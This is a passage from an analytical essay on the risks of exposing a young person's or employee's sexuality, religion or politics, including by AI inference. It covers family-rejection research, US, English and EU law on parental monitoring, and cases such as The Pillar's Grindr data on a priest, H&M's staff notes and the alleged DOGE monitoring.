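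Mehrotra also found that Accountable2You flagged a government web page of resources for LGBT young people. After WIRED asked about the apps, Google removed both from its store for misusing features intended for people with disabilities.

Adults at least formally agree to install these apps, unlike a child whose parent secretly reads their phone. But it is hard to refuse a leader who has influence over one's friendships and standing in the church, and a member who refuses may seem to have something to hide. A tool with one stated purpose can also quickly come to be used for another. In one case, an app that a man installed to stop himself looking at pornography gave his leader a reason to ask about his sexuality.

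### When parents learn that a child is gay

The most cited research on parents' reactions is by Caitlin Ryan and colleagues. For *Family Rejection as a Predictor of Negative Health Outcomes* (2009), they surveyed 224 white and Latino lesbian, gay and bisexual people aged 21 to 25 in the San Francisco area. Participants reported how often during their teenage years their parents or caregivers had reacted in any of 51 rejecting ways. The odds of having attempted suicide were 8.4 times as high among those who had experienced the most rejection as among those who had experienced little or none.

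Campaigners often misreport this odds ratio of 8.4 as "eight times as likely". If 20% of the accepted group had attempted suicide, their odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 8.4 times as high would mean about 68% had attempted suicide, which is 3.4 times the share and still a very large difference.

The study can't establish how much of this difference rejection caused. Participants were remembering events from years earlier, and someone who is depressed may remember a parent's behaviour more harshly. Parents who reject a gay son may also drink, hit him or neglect him for other reasons. A teenager's despair could also come first and make the household angrier. Ryan and colleagues recruited people through LGBT venues and organisations in one unusually tolerant region, so their results may not apply elsewhere. It would be surprising if severe rejection did no harm, but the 8.4 figure is not a prediction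 for any particular boy.

Rejection is also different from outing. *Stress of Being Outed to Parents* (McCauley and colleagues, 2024) examined outing more directly, using a survey of more than 9,000 LGBTQ Americans aged 13 to 17. Those who found it stressful to be outed to their parents without their consent had more symptoms of depression and less family support than those who had not been outed. This is again a correlation from a single survey. An unsupportive family could explain both the stress and the depression, in which case the lack of consent might matter less than who found out.

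The Trevor Project, an American suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, runs much larger surveys. In its 2024 national survey of more than 18,000 people aged 13 to 24, 39% had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 12% had attempted it. In the 2022 survey, 14% had attempted suicide, according to Keierleber, and only 37% said their homes were affirming. Respondents that year who felt strongly supported by their families were less than half as likely to have attempted suicide as those who didn't. The charity recruits through social media, so its samples don't represent all LGBTQ young people, and children who hide their identity from a strict family may be less likely to take part.

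In a Trevor Project analysis published in 2022, 14% of LGBTQ young people said their parents or caregivers had kicked them out or abandoned them, and 40% of those said it was because of their LGBTQ identity. That is nearly 6% of the whole sample, which lies between the 2% and 9% thresholds in the earlier expected-harm example. The figure includes transgender people, whose parents may react differently, and doesn't show how the parents found out. It also leaves out children whose parents beat them, or send them to someone who promises to change them, but keep them at home.

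### Parents who respond with support

Most parents don't do any of this. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 1,197 LGBT adults, most of those who had told their parents said it was difficult, but relatively few said it had damaged the relationship. Americans view homosexuality more favourably now than when many of the respondents were teenagers.

Acceptance is also linked to better health. In *Family Acceptance in Adolescence*, a 2010 study of 245 young adults, Ryan and colleagues found that those with more accepting families had higher self-esteem and better general health, and were less likely to have attempted suicide. The cautions about the study of rejection apply here too. But if acceptance does help, a mother who could accept her son can't help him in this way until he knows that she does. These findings are the strongest evidence available to people who think she should be told.

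In *Parents' Awareness of Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Youths' Sexual Orientation* (2005), Anthony D'Augelli, Arnold Grossman and Michael Starks studied 293 teenagers and compared those whose parents knew their orientation with those whose parents didn't. Those whose parents knew had suffered more verbal abuse from them over it in the past, but at the time of the interview they reported more family support and felt less ashamed of being gay. This may mean that many families have a bad period and then recover, though the two groups were probably different from the start, because children with gentler parents are more likely to tell them.

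Nearly all the encouraging evidence comes from people who chose to come out. They usually tell a parent they trust, at a time when they can cope if it goes badly. Some wait until they have a job and a flat. A boy whose mother learns about his sexuality from an AI assistant has had no chance to choose whom to tell or when. If he has been silent because he expects a bad reaction, the average result for people who came out is too optimistic for him, though it may be about right if he has only been embarrassed.

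### A child who has left the faith

Many children disagree with their parents about religion, and for most of them discovery would cause little conflict. In Pew's 2019 survey of American parents and teenagers, about half of the teenagers didn't share all of their parent's religious beliefs. Of that half, roughly a third said the parent didn't know, and only about one in six said the difference caused at least some conflict at home. These figures suggest that expulsion is unusual, but they cover every kind of disagreement, including minor ones such as believing in God but doubting the virgin birth.

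In strict communities the consequences can be much worse, and they may come from a rule as well as from a parent's anger. Jehovah's Witnesses largely shun baptised members whom a congregation has removed. Family life can continue within a shared home, so a 15-year-old wouldn't necessarily lose contact with her parents at once, but relatives elsewhere are expected to keep contact to a minimum. In *Grieving the Living* (2021), an interview study by Heather Ransom and colleagues, former Witnesses described the loss of family and friends as something like bereavement.

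Simon Cottee interviewed 35 former Muslims in Britain and Canada for *The Apostates* (2015). Many had hidden their loss of faith from their families, sometimes for years, because they feared rejection or didn't want to bring shame and grief on parents they were often still fond of. Hiding it also brought loneliness and the strain of praying without belief.

Violence is harder to measure. *Apostates as a Hidden Population of Abuse Victims* (2021), a survey by Hari Parekh and Vincent Egan of more than 200 people who had left a religion, found that former Muslims were more likely than former Christians to report being assaulted for leaving. People who have been abused may be more likely to join support groups for former believers and to answer such a survey, so the study gives good reason to believe that the violence exists but little idea of how common it is.

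Nearly everyone in these studies was an adult who had already left, and many had chosen the timing. A 15-year-old who is exposed can't move out, and may be less sure than they were. If her parents send her to a religious boarding school, she could lose her friends over a doubt that might have passed. But some parents in strict communities would rather keep the secret than lose their daughter, and could shield her from relatives or clergy.

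### Political rifts

There is much less evidence that people are seriously harmed when their politics are exposed. In *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties*, M. Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla (2018) used smartphone location data to estimate how long Americans stayed at Thanksgiving dinner in 2016, just after the presidential election. When hosts and guests came from areas that had voted for opposing parties, dinners were 30 to 50 minutes shorter than the others, which averaged a little over four hours. That is much less serious than losing a home. Chen and Rohla also inferred people's politics from where they lived, so they couldn't tell which families had really disagreed.

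Lasting estrangement sometimes follows a difference in values. Megan Gilligan, Jill Suitor and Karl Pillemer studied 561 families with older mothers for *Estrangement Between Mothers and Adult Children* (2015). Mothers were much more likely to be estranged from a child whose values they thought differed from their own. It made little difference whether the child had broken wider social norms, for example by getting into trouble with the law. "Values" included religion and general outlook as well as politics. Estrangement may also lead a mother to see her child's values as more different from her own than she used to.

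These children were adults, so they could leave and their mothers could let them go. When a 15-year-old turns out to support the other party, the usual result is probably an argument. The exceptions are likely to be families that treat politics like a strict religion, or families where the view relates to something else the parents care about. For example, if a girl in a conservative Christian home supports same-sex marriage, her parents may start to wonder about her sexuality too.

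In countries where the state punishes dissent, having a political view exposed can be far more dangerous than any reaction at home. The parents may be the safest people to find out, and the company that stores the conversation may be a greater worry than they are.

### The child who was wrongly labelled

A straight boy whose father believes he is gay can suffer most of what a gay boy would. His father may insult him, take away his phone or lock him out of the house because of that belief, even though it is wrong.

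Most of the victims could even be people who were wrongly labelled. The 80% test in the previous section labelled 242 of 1,000 boys as gay, and 186 of those were straight. If the parents of one labelled boy in 20 did something seriously harmful, they would harm about 12 boys, nine of them straight. This assumes that every parent believes the result and that parents of straight and gay boys are equally likely to do harm, but straight boys would still be the majority under quite different assumptions.

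A mistake is difficult to correct. A boy wrongly labeled gay can deny it, but a frightened gay boy would too, so a suspicious father learns little from the denial. Having a girlfriend might look like a cover. A daughter wrongly reported to have lost her faith has a similar problem, because a secret unbeliever in a devout home would also go to church. Political labels are easier to correct, because a child can explain what they think and has less reason to lie about it.

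School alerts show that a child's explanation can count for little once adults have a machine's report. At Marana High School in Arizona, a student drafting an email about a bad grade typed a tasteless joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it, but monitoring software had already captured it. The principal phoned within the hour and suspended him, even though his mother explained that it was a joke and he had a spotless record. His family has sued, and Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, thinks he has a strong case. Schools have particular reasons to overreact to a threat of violence, so parents may be more willing to listen than the principal was. But a boy whom an assistant has called gay because of his taste in music has no evidence comparable to the account of a witness who heard the student make the joke.

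Some wrongly labelled children would lose very little. If a kind mother told her straight son that she would love him whoever he brought home, he might laugh and forget about it, though he would still know that she had gone through his messages.

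## How far the law lets parents look

A parent who reads a child's messages usually breaks no law. Most of the legal disputes have been about narrower matters, such as secretly recorded phone calls and what a school may hide from parents, and hardly any involved AI. The rulings make fairly clear what a parent may look at, but they don't require anyone to help the parent interpret it.

### Recording a child's calls

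US federal wiretap law makes it a crime to intercept a call or message unless at least one person in the conversation consents. A parent who secretly records a daughter's call with her father has no such consent, but many US courts let the parent consent on the child's behalf, which they call *vicarious consent*.

The leading case is *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes Kentucky. In May 1995 Sandra Pollock, a divorced mother, attached a tape recorder to her bedroom phone and recorded her 14-year-old daughter Courtney talking to her father and stepmother. Sandra said she feared that the father was emotionally abusing Courtney. The court held that a parent may consent for a minor child if the parent has a "good faith, objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that the child's interests require the recording. Sandra had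 to sincerely believe this and have grounds that a reasonable person would accept.

Parents can't pass the test just by reciting what the judges called the "magic words" about a child's best interest. Courtney and her stepmother disputed Sandra's stated motive. They said Sandra had read in Courtney's diary that Courtney had a lawyer, and the stepmother said Sandra mainly wanted to overhear Courtney's conversations with the lawyer. The lower court had ruled for Sandra without a trial, but the Sixth Circuit sent the question of her motive to a jury. Unlike a jury, which could hear from both mother and daughter, an AI assistant hears only from the parent.

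The first federal court to accept vicarious consent, in Utah in 1993, did so for children aged three and five, who were too young to consent for themselves. The Sixth Circuit extended it to a 14-year-old and declined to set an age limit because children mature at different rates. An Alabama court required reasonable grounds to believe that the other parent was abusing, threatening or intimidating the child. A Michigan court rejected the doctrine because it found no sign that Congress intended such an exception. South Carolina's highest court has since adopted the good-faith test, according to Winston & Strawn's *South Carolina Supreme Court Holds Parent May Vicariously Consent to Wiretap*.

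A father might need this defence if he installed spyware that copied his daughter's messages as she sent them. It would be weak if he only wanted to know whether she still believed in God. He would almost certainly fail the Alabama test. The Sixth Circuit's examples of when the doctrine is necessary were verbal, emotional and sexual abuse, but under its test he could argue that faith is part of his daughter's welfare. A judge might be reluctant to say he was wrong, since American courts try not to decide religious questions, but the father would still have to explain why secret interception was necessary.

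Most parents will never need the defence, because federal courts generally count only the capture of a message in transit as interception. Scrolling through old messages on a child's phone doesn't count. A separate federal law covers unauthorised access to messages stored with an online service, which could matter if a parent guesses the password to a teenager's account.

Passing the test only protects a parent from liability. If the jury believed Sandra, she would owe no damages for the recordings, but the phone company would not have had to tap the line for her.

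### Parents against the state

American parents also have constitutional rights over a child's upbringing, won mostly in disputes with governments. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), it let Amish parents keep their children out of school after the eighth grade. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), where grandparents wanted more visits than the mother would allow, the leading opinion presumed that fit parents act in their children's best interests.

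The children in *Yoder* were 14 and 15, and Justice William Douglas thought the court should have asked what they wanted. Only one of them testified about her own religious views. The majority replied that nobody had shown a conflict between these parents and their children, and left open what should happen if someone did. A father who asks an AI about his daughter's faith may have such a conflict, so *Yoder* is weaker support for him than it appears.

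The most recent case is *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), in which the Supreme Court blocked a Maryland school district's policy of not letting parents opt their children out of storybooks with LGBTQ characters (Education Week, 2026). Those parents objected to what the school taught, but other parents have since used the ruling to argue about what schools don't tell them.

### What schools must tell parents

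The closest American cases concern gender identity rather than sexuality, religion or politics. The legal question is similar, because a school knows something about a pupil that the pupil doesn't want her parents to learn.

California told schools not to disclose a pupil's gender identity to parents unless the pupil consented. Parents challenged the state's policies in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*. Two of them, under the names John and Jane Poe, said their daughter's school hadn't told them when she began to present as a boy there during seventh grade. They found out from a doctor after she attempted suicide. On 2 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the parents who objected to the policies were likely to win, and it let an injunction against the policies take effect while the state appealed.

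The court reasoned that the policies probably interfered with religious parents' right to guide their children's religious development. It also found that they probably violated every objecting parent's right to take part in decisions about a child's mental health, because gender dysphoria (distress over a mismatch between one's body and one's gender identity) has an important bearing on a child's mental health. The majority accepted that a state could still bar schools from making disclosures to parents who would engage in abuse. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, objected to settling hard legal questions in a few weeks without oral argument, though she didn't deny that parents have rights over their children's upbringing.

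Wickham (2026), in *Coalition urges 9th Circuit to uphold parental rights*, reported in September 2026 that California was still appealing *Mirabelli*. According to the parents' lawyers, the state now argued that parents have no right to know unless they specifically ask.

By contrast, in *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee*, a Massachusetts case, the First Circuit, another appeals court, held that a school could use a pupil's chosen name and pronouns without telling the parents unless the pupil consented. The Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal on 20 April 2026, according to Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026). That left the school's victory in place, but it doesn't mean the justices agree with the result. The First Circuit's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Mirabelli*, and the justices may eventually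 have to choose between them. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court punts on school secret gender transition cases* reported that the Court also declined to hear *Littlejohn*, a similar case from Florida.

California also has a law, AB 1955, that stops school districts from requiring staff to reveal a pupil's sexual orientation, gender identity or gender expression without the pupil's consent. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended it for seven parents, and only for information about their own children who show symptoms of gender dysphoria (*City of Huntington Beach v. Newsom* (2026)). The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties group, corrected reports that the court had blocked the law more widely. In September a California judge let the Chino Valley school district disclose a child's gender identity to parents who ask, but kept the ban on its policy of notifying parents automatically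 (LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student’s gender identity* (2026)).

The Ninth Circuit's order left AB 1955's protection for sexual orientation in force even for the seven parents. *Mirabelli*'s argument about mental health covers gender dysphoria because it is a medical diagnosis, and being gay is not. A mother who wanted her son's school to tell her he was gay would need a different argument, perhaps one based on her religious beliefs about sexuality.

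Religious parents could make a better argument about lost faith, since the court spoke explicitly of guiding a child's religious development. But it was objecting to schools that helped a child transition as well as keeping it secret from the parents. A teacher who hears a pupil say she no longer prays, and doesn't tell her parents, isn't helping her do anything. *Mirabelli* supports parents' claims even less on politics, which is not a medical condition and usually not a religious matter.

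All these rulings bind governments, including public schools, but not the companies that make AI assistants. A father therefore can't use *Mirabelli* to make ChatGPT answer questions about his daughter, and she can't use *Foote* to stop it from answering. The cases would matter if a public school ran an assistant on its pupils' accounts, or if a state passed a law forbidding assistants to answer parents. Parents would probably challenge such a law as an intrusion on their rights, and the companies might object that it restricts what they can say.

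How soon parents could sue depends partly on *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson*, which the Supreme Court was due to hear on 7 December 2026. Parents in Washington State are challenging a law on how shelters notify the families of runaway children, although none of their own children has run away. Gooding (2026) reports in *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question* that the state warned a win for the parents could invite challenges to older laws that let minors consent to some health care themselves.

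### The child's own right to privacy

Other countries' law gives more weight to the child. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. Article 14 protects their freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets parents guide them in line with their "evolving capacities". The convention binds governments, so a child usually can't sue a parent under it.

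The committee that monitors the convention applied it to digital life in *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*. The comment advises that parents' monitoring be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities. It also asks governments to prohibit practices that interfere with children's freedom of thought and belief, and gives inference by automated systems as an example. A general comment is guidance that doesn't bind courts, but this one comes closer than any American ruling to distinguishing between reading what a child wrote and using a machine to work out what she believes. The blog Parenting for a Digital Future (2021) notes in its discussion of the comment that children generally want freedom earlier than their parents want to give it.

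English law has a more developed account of how a child's authority grows. In 1985 the House of Lords rejected a challenge by Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother, to official guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The judges held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves, which lawyers now call *Gillick competence*. Lord Fraser, one of the judges, endorsed an earlier judge's view that a parent's authority "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

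The High Court went further in 2006, when another mother, Sue Axon, argued that doctors should have to tell parents before advising a girl on abortion. It held that parents have no right to be told if the girl is competent to decide for herself. Both cases were about medical treatment, and competence depends on the decision, so they don't establish that a 15-year-old may keep her religion secret from her father. But it would be odd to consider her mature enough to have an abortion without his knowledge and not mature enough to keep her religious beliefs private.

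The UK also regulates the tools that parents use. The Children's Code sets data protection standards for online services that children are likely to use. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Parental controls* that, under the code's eleventh standard, a service that lets parents monitor a child must show the child a clear sign, such as a lit icon, whenever monitoring is active. The ICO also wants services to tell parents about the child's right to privacy. In its guidance for auditors, it warns that hidden monitoring risks breaching Article 16 of the UN convention, and recommends that parental controls end automatically when the child turns 18.

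The eleventh standard largely doesn't apply to a general assistant, because the assistant isn't a monitoring service and the father uses it from his own account. If he pastes in his daughter's messages, the assistant can't show an icon on her screen to warn her. The company that makes the assistant might have to warn her if it sold the same analysis as a feature for parents.

### Household use in the European Union

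The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, a family would need a legal basis for keeping an address book. The exemption probably covers a father who uploads his daughter's messages for his own information.

A father could lose the household exemption by sharing the answer too widely. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, who taught confirmation classes in a Swedish parish and had published web pages about her colleagues, including one who was working part-time with an injured foot. The pages weren't a household matter because anyone on the internet could read them. A father who posted online that his daughter had left the faith, so that fellow believers could pray for her, would be in much the same position.

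The exemption covers the father, but not the company whose assistant he uses. According to a recital to the GDPR, an official explanatory note, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The company must therefore have a legal basis for handling the messages, keep them secure and limit what it does with them. It also needs a special justification to process data about religious belief, political opinions or sexual orientation, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal these traits only indirectly. The most obvious justification is explicit consent, which neither the daughter nor the friends she was writing to have given.

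It is less certain that the company breaks the law whenever its assistant answers such a question. The company could argue that it can't check everything users paste in, or that it merely carries out their instructions. The first argument is quite strong for a stray remark in a long document. It is weaker when the father has typed "Is she still a believer?", because the assistant then has to work out the sensitive trait to answer.

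The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. It places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems, and on *deployers*, who use them, but exempts people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. So the father has no duties as a deployer, but the provider still has its own. Few of the provider's duties deal with this kind of question, and the Act's ban on inferring beliefs or orientation from biometric data, such as photographs of faces, doesn't cover text messages.

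### A father's question about a 15-year-old's faith

Suppose a father copies two years of messages from his 15-year-old daughter's phone, uploads them to an AI and asks whether she is still a believer. In the United States, he has probably broken no law if he could open the phone without breaking into an online account. In England, she has a fair claim to some privacy because she is likely competent to make her own decisions, but no rule plainly forbids him to look. In the EU, the household exemption probably covers him, and the harder legal questions are about the AI company's obligations.

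So in most places the father may read the messages, and no law requires the assistant to interpret them for him. Lawmakers' trust in parents could be a reason for the assistant to help anyway, but lawmakers also had practical reasons not to forbid parents from reading the messages. Few people want the police to investigate every parent who picks up a teenager's phone, and few 15-year-olds would take their fathers to court. Those reasons don't apply to an assistant, which can decline to answer without anyone intruding on the family.

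The rules that let a father read his daughter's messages also don't ensure that an AI's inferences from them are accurate. If she has written that she no longer believes, he can lawfully read that himself. If she hasn't, the assistant would be making a new claim about her, perhaps a false one.

If the daughter were nine, her father's legal position would be stronger almost everywhere. Courts would be unlikely to consider her competent to manage her own privacy, and the first vicarious consent cases involved even younger children. In the United States, a federal law on children's online privacy also lets parents review what websites and apps have collected from a child under 13. The UN convention and the Children's Code would still protect her, so a monitoring app in the UK should tell her, in words she can understand, that her father can see her messages. He would also have less need to ask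 an AI assistant about her religion, since most nine-year-olds will answer a parent's question about God.

At 19 she is an adult, so vicarious consent and the constitutional rulings about raising children no longer apply. If he logs in to her account without permission, he may be breaking the same laws a stranger would, even if he pays her phone bill. Federal law gives parents the right to inspect a child's school records, according to LA School Report, but that right passed to her at 18. A college may still share her records with parents who claim her as a dependant for tax.

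The household exemption, however, doesn't depend on her age. If she left her old phone at home and he uploaded the messages on it, the GDPR probably still wouldn't apply to him, though other privacy laws might. The GDPR would still apply to the company, which could no longer argue that he was acting on behalf of a child.

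## Employers and religious institutions as requesters

An employer who wants to know whether someone is gay, Muslim or a socialist is usually asking about an adult who agreed to do a job. That agreement lets a manager check when she arrives, how well she works and how she treats customers, but it doesn't cover whom she loves or how she votes. Unlike a 15-year-old at home, she can leave if she dislikes the questions, but she would lose her income, so being able to leave protects her less than it seems to.

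Employers also have a selfish reason not to ask, since knowing the answer can hurt them. A manager who has no idea that a salesman is gay can't have passed him over for that reason, and can say so in court. Once the manager has asked an AI assistant, there may be a record of the question, and any later decision about the salesman's pay or shifts looks suspicious.

### Security, public roles and shared faith

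The best arguments for letting employers ask concern security clearances, public roles and religious work.

For decades, government officials argued that gay employees couldn't be trusted with secrets because spies could blackmail them, though the threat of dismissal was a large part of what made them vulnerable. In 1995 President Bill Clinton barred US officials from doubting someone's fitness for a security clearance solely because of their sexual orientation. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Jeanette Smith and Graeme Grady, whom Britain's Royal Air Force had discharged for being gay. The court objected to the investigations as well as the discharges, because the military police had kept asking Smith and Grady about their sex lives after both had admitted being gay.

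Political views are a harder case, since an employer has good reason not to let a supporter of an armed group guard an armoury. But very few employees plan to betray their employer. Suppose five of an agency's 10,000 employees do, and the agency screens everyone's messages with the 80% test from the section on base rates. The test would flag four of the five, along with 1,999 loyal colleagues. Vetting officers would do better to look for threats, unexplained payments or contact with the armed group. This follows much the same distinction between danger and identity as the middle position.

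Employers also have a fair interest in what staff in public roles say publicly. A police force may need to act if an officer calls for violence against immigrants, but it can read his posts without asking an AI to infer anything. If only a classifier can detect his views, they haven't yet damaged public trust in him. They might still affect how he treats people, though complaints and arrest records would be better evidence of that.

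Religious employers have the strongest claim to know what an employee believes, because a mosque can't reasonably be expected to keep an imam who no longer believes in God. It can ask him, but he may lie, especially if he would lose his house and most of his friends along with the job. A secret check might be the only way to find out, but it would take away his chance to prepare for those losses. American Catholics have argued about secret checks on priests since 2021, although those checks concerned sexual conduct rather than belief.

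### The priest and the location data

Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill was general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, in effect the country's highest-ranking priest who wasn't a bishop. He resigned in July 2021, just before the Catholic news site The Pillar published *Pillar Investigates* (2021). The article reported that a phone linked to him had sent signals from Grindr, a dating app used mostly by gay men, almost daily during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020.

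The data came from a commercial vendor and identified each phone by a number, not a name. The Pillar looked for a phone used consistently at the conference's headquarters and staff residence. One such phone had also been at meetings Burrill attended, at his family's lake house, near his relatives' homes and at a flat in his home town where public listings named him as a resident. Few other people could have been in all those places. The Pillar then traced the same phone to gay bars and a bathhouse in Las Vegas.

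The evidence that the phone was Burrill's seems strong, but the evidence of what he did with it is weaker. Boorstein and Kelly (2023) pointed out in the Washington Post that such data show when and where someone opened an app, but don't prove that any conversation or meeting took place. Grindr said it had repeatedly asked The Pillar for the data to check whether they came from its app, and had received nothing. The Pillar nevertheless described the findings as evidence of "serial sexual misconduct". It also wrote at length about priests who had used such apps to abuse minors, though it acknowledged there was no evidence that Burrill had been in contact with any minors.

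Boorstein and Kelly found that the effort went well beyond one priest. A Denver non-profit called Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal had spent at least $4 million and approached more than a dozen bishops with information from dating-app data. The group looked for phones that spent several nights at a priests' residence, or used an app for days in a row at a seminary. Its president, Jayd Henricks, took the results to bishops, who knew where their priests lived and could help match phones to names. The apps included OkCupid, which people of all orientations use, but most of the data appeared to come from Grindr. People familiar with the project said its organisers were focused on gay priests.

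In *Working for Church Renewal*, Henricks (2023) defended the project as a response to the scandal over Theodore McCarrick, a former cardinal who had abused young men for decades while rising through the Church. He argued that the bishops had failed so badly that they needed help from lay Catholics. He also said that the group had looked at apps for straight people too, followed the law and shared its findings only with a few bishops and heads of seminaries. The Rev. Gerald Murray, a canon lawyer in New York, told the Post that priests promise celibacy publicly, so scandalous breaches are a matter of public interest.

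The bishops' failure over McCarrick is a serious reason to want independent checks on priests, and the group cited that abuse scandal to justify its search. But Henricks wrote that the group had found no cases of illegality such as the abuse of minors. App signals rarely reveal the other person's age, so the search was much better at finding gay men than abusers.

Murray's argument about celibacy is stronger, because these employees did promise to be celibate. It still doesn't justify a search for gay priests, since a priest's orientation doesn't show whether he has kept that promise. Even using the app isn't clearly a breach. Jennifer Haselberger, a canon lawyer who has worked for several dioceses, told the Post that merely having Grindr on a phone doesn't violate the commandment that covers priests' sexual conduct. Another canon lawyer said it carries no automatic penalty, though a bishop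 may choose to act.

The consequences for most of the priests are unknown. One person familiar with the project told the Post that some might miss promotions or retire early without learning why. A priest in that position can't explain himself or correct a mistake. Christian (2023), in *Tracking priests on dating apps*, reported another worry that such tracking could make it harder for the Church to help clergy who are struggling with celibacy.

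Burrill's bishop put him in charge of a parish in June 2022. Burrill later sued Grindr. *Burrill v. Grindr complaint for damages* alleges that the Denver group bought his data and passed it to The Pillar. Henricks denied this in an email quoted in the Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*. In April 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent the case to private arbitration because Burrill had accepted Grindr's terms by pressing a button, according to *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025).

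None of these accounts mentions AI, and the project cost millions of dollars and required expert help. A bishop could now give an assistant a seminarian's essays and emails for almost nothing, but its answer would be less reliable than phone location data. Boorstein and Kelly cite experts' estimates that about a third of US priests are gay. At that base rate, two-thirds of the priests the 80% test labelled gay would be gay, compared with 23% of the teenage boys it labelled gay. The remaining third of those priests would be straight.

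### H&M's notes on its staff

The clothing company H&M collected sensitive information through ordinary conversations between supervisors and staff. *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), a press release from the Hamburg regulator that the EU's data protection board (EDPB) republished, describes this practice at a service centre in Nuremberg. From at least 2014, team leaders held "Welcome Back Talks" with staff who had been on holiday or off sick, and in many cases recorded their symptoms and diagnoses. Some supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversation, and stored some of these details on a network drive. Up to 50 other managers could read parts of these notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs.

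The notes were discovered in October 2019, when a configuration error made them accessible to the whole company for several hours. The regulator demanded the drive, received about 60 gigabytes of data and questioned many witnesses. It fined H&M €35.3 million. The company apologised and agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation.

Many of these employees had presumably told their supervisors the truth, so the case had little to do with accuracy. Their complaint fits Nissenbaum's account of privacy well. A woman who mentions to her supervisor over coffee that she was away for a religious festival doesn't expect the remark to turn up in a file that helps decide her future. A manager with an AI assistant could search years of chat messages and ask which members of his team were devout, without keeping a file on religion.

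### Watching public employees' politics

The 2025 allegations about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) centred on the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Reuters, Trump appointees told managers there that AI was monitoring Microsoft Teams and other communication tools for hostility to Trump and Musk. One manager reportedly told staff to be careful what they said, typed and did. Reuters couldn't confirm that anyone had used the AI.

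In The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon*, an EPA spokesperson called the report "categorically false" and said the agency wasn't monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. The denial didn't cover written chats, which were part of the allegation. The EPA later told Reuters that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but wasn't using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. Reuters noted that this didn't directly address surveillance.

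It remains unclear whether the monitoring happened. The rumour could affect staff either way, because an employee who has heard the manager's warning will be careful even if nobody is reading. The software, if it existed, would have had trouble telling an employee's opinions from her work. For example, an EPA employee who forwards a citizen's angry letter about Musk sends a message full of hostile language that isn't her own.

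In September 2026 federal judge George O'Toole temporarily blocked agencies from asking job applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that he thought the unions challenging the question were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest in inquiring into the political beliefs of applicants". If the government can't justify asking applicants openly, it would have even more trouble justifying a search for their political beliefs without their knowledge.

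The following month Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had illegally shared millions of employees' records with DOGE. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), she found that the government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the agency. The ruling doesn't show that anyone searched those records for political views.

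Michelle (2026), in *Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence*, reports that more employers are using AI to analyse applicants' public online activity before making an offer. An employer may only want to find threats or racist abuse, but the posts it searches often mention a church, a partner or a protest. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised federal agencies that using AI to help evaluate applicants usually doesn't count as "high impact", a category that requires testing and monitoring for harm. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) explains that OPM's reasoning depends on an official independently reviewing the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that an AI's summary or recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision even when a human formally makes it. The memo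 isn't about political views, but an official who reads in an AI summary that an applicant seems "ideologically driven" may never look at the posts it was based on.

### What European law forbids

Employers can't rely on the household exemption that probably covers a father, so the GDPR applies to them in full, including Article 9, which requires a special justification for using data on sensitive traits. Explicit consent is one such justification, but it is harder to rely on at work because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their boss. Another covers information that a person has clearly made public, such as a politician's party membership. That would be hard to apply to a conclusion an AI drew from someone's holiday photos.

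Religious bodies have their own exception, which lets them process such data about their members and people in regular contact with them, as part of their legitimate activities and with suitable safeguards. They may not pass the data to outsiders without consent. The exception plainly allows a parish to keep a list of its members, but a bishop who bought data on his priests' use of dating apps would find it much harder to defend that as a legitimate activity.

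The Court of Justice's 2022 ruling on indirect evidence concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of interests were published online, including their partners' names. Readers can usually work out a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* discusses, the court held that Article 9 covers processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed, even if that information is incorrect. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 9 on the grounds that the AI guessed wrong.

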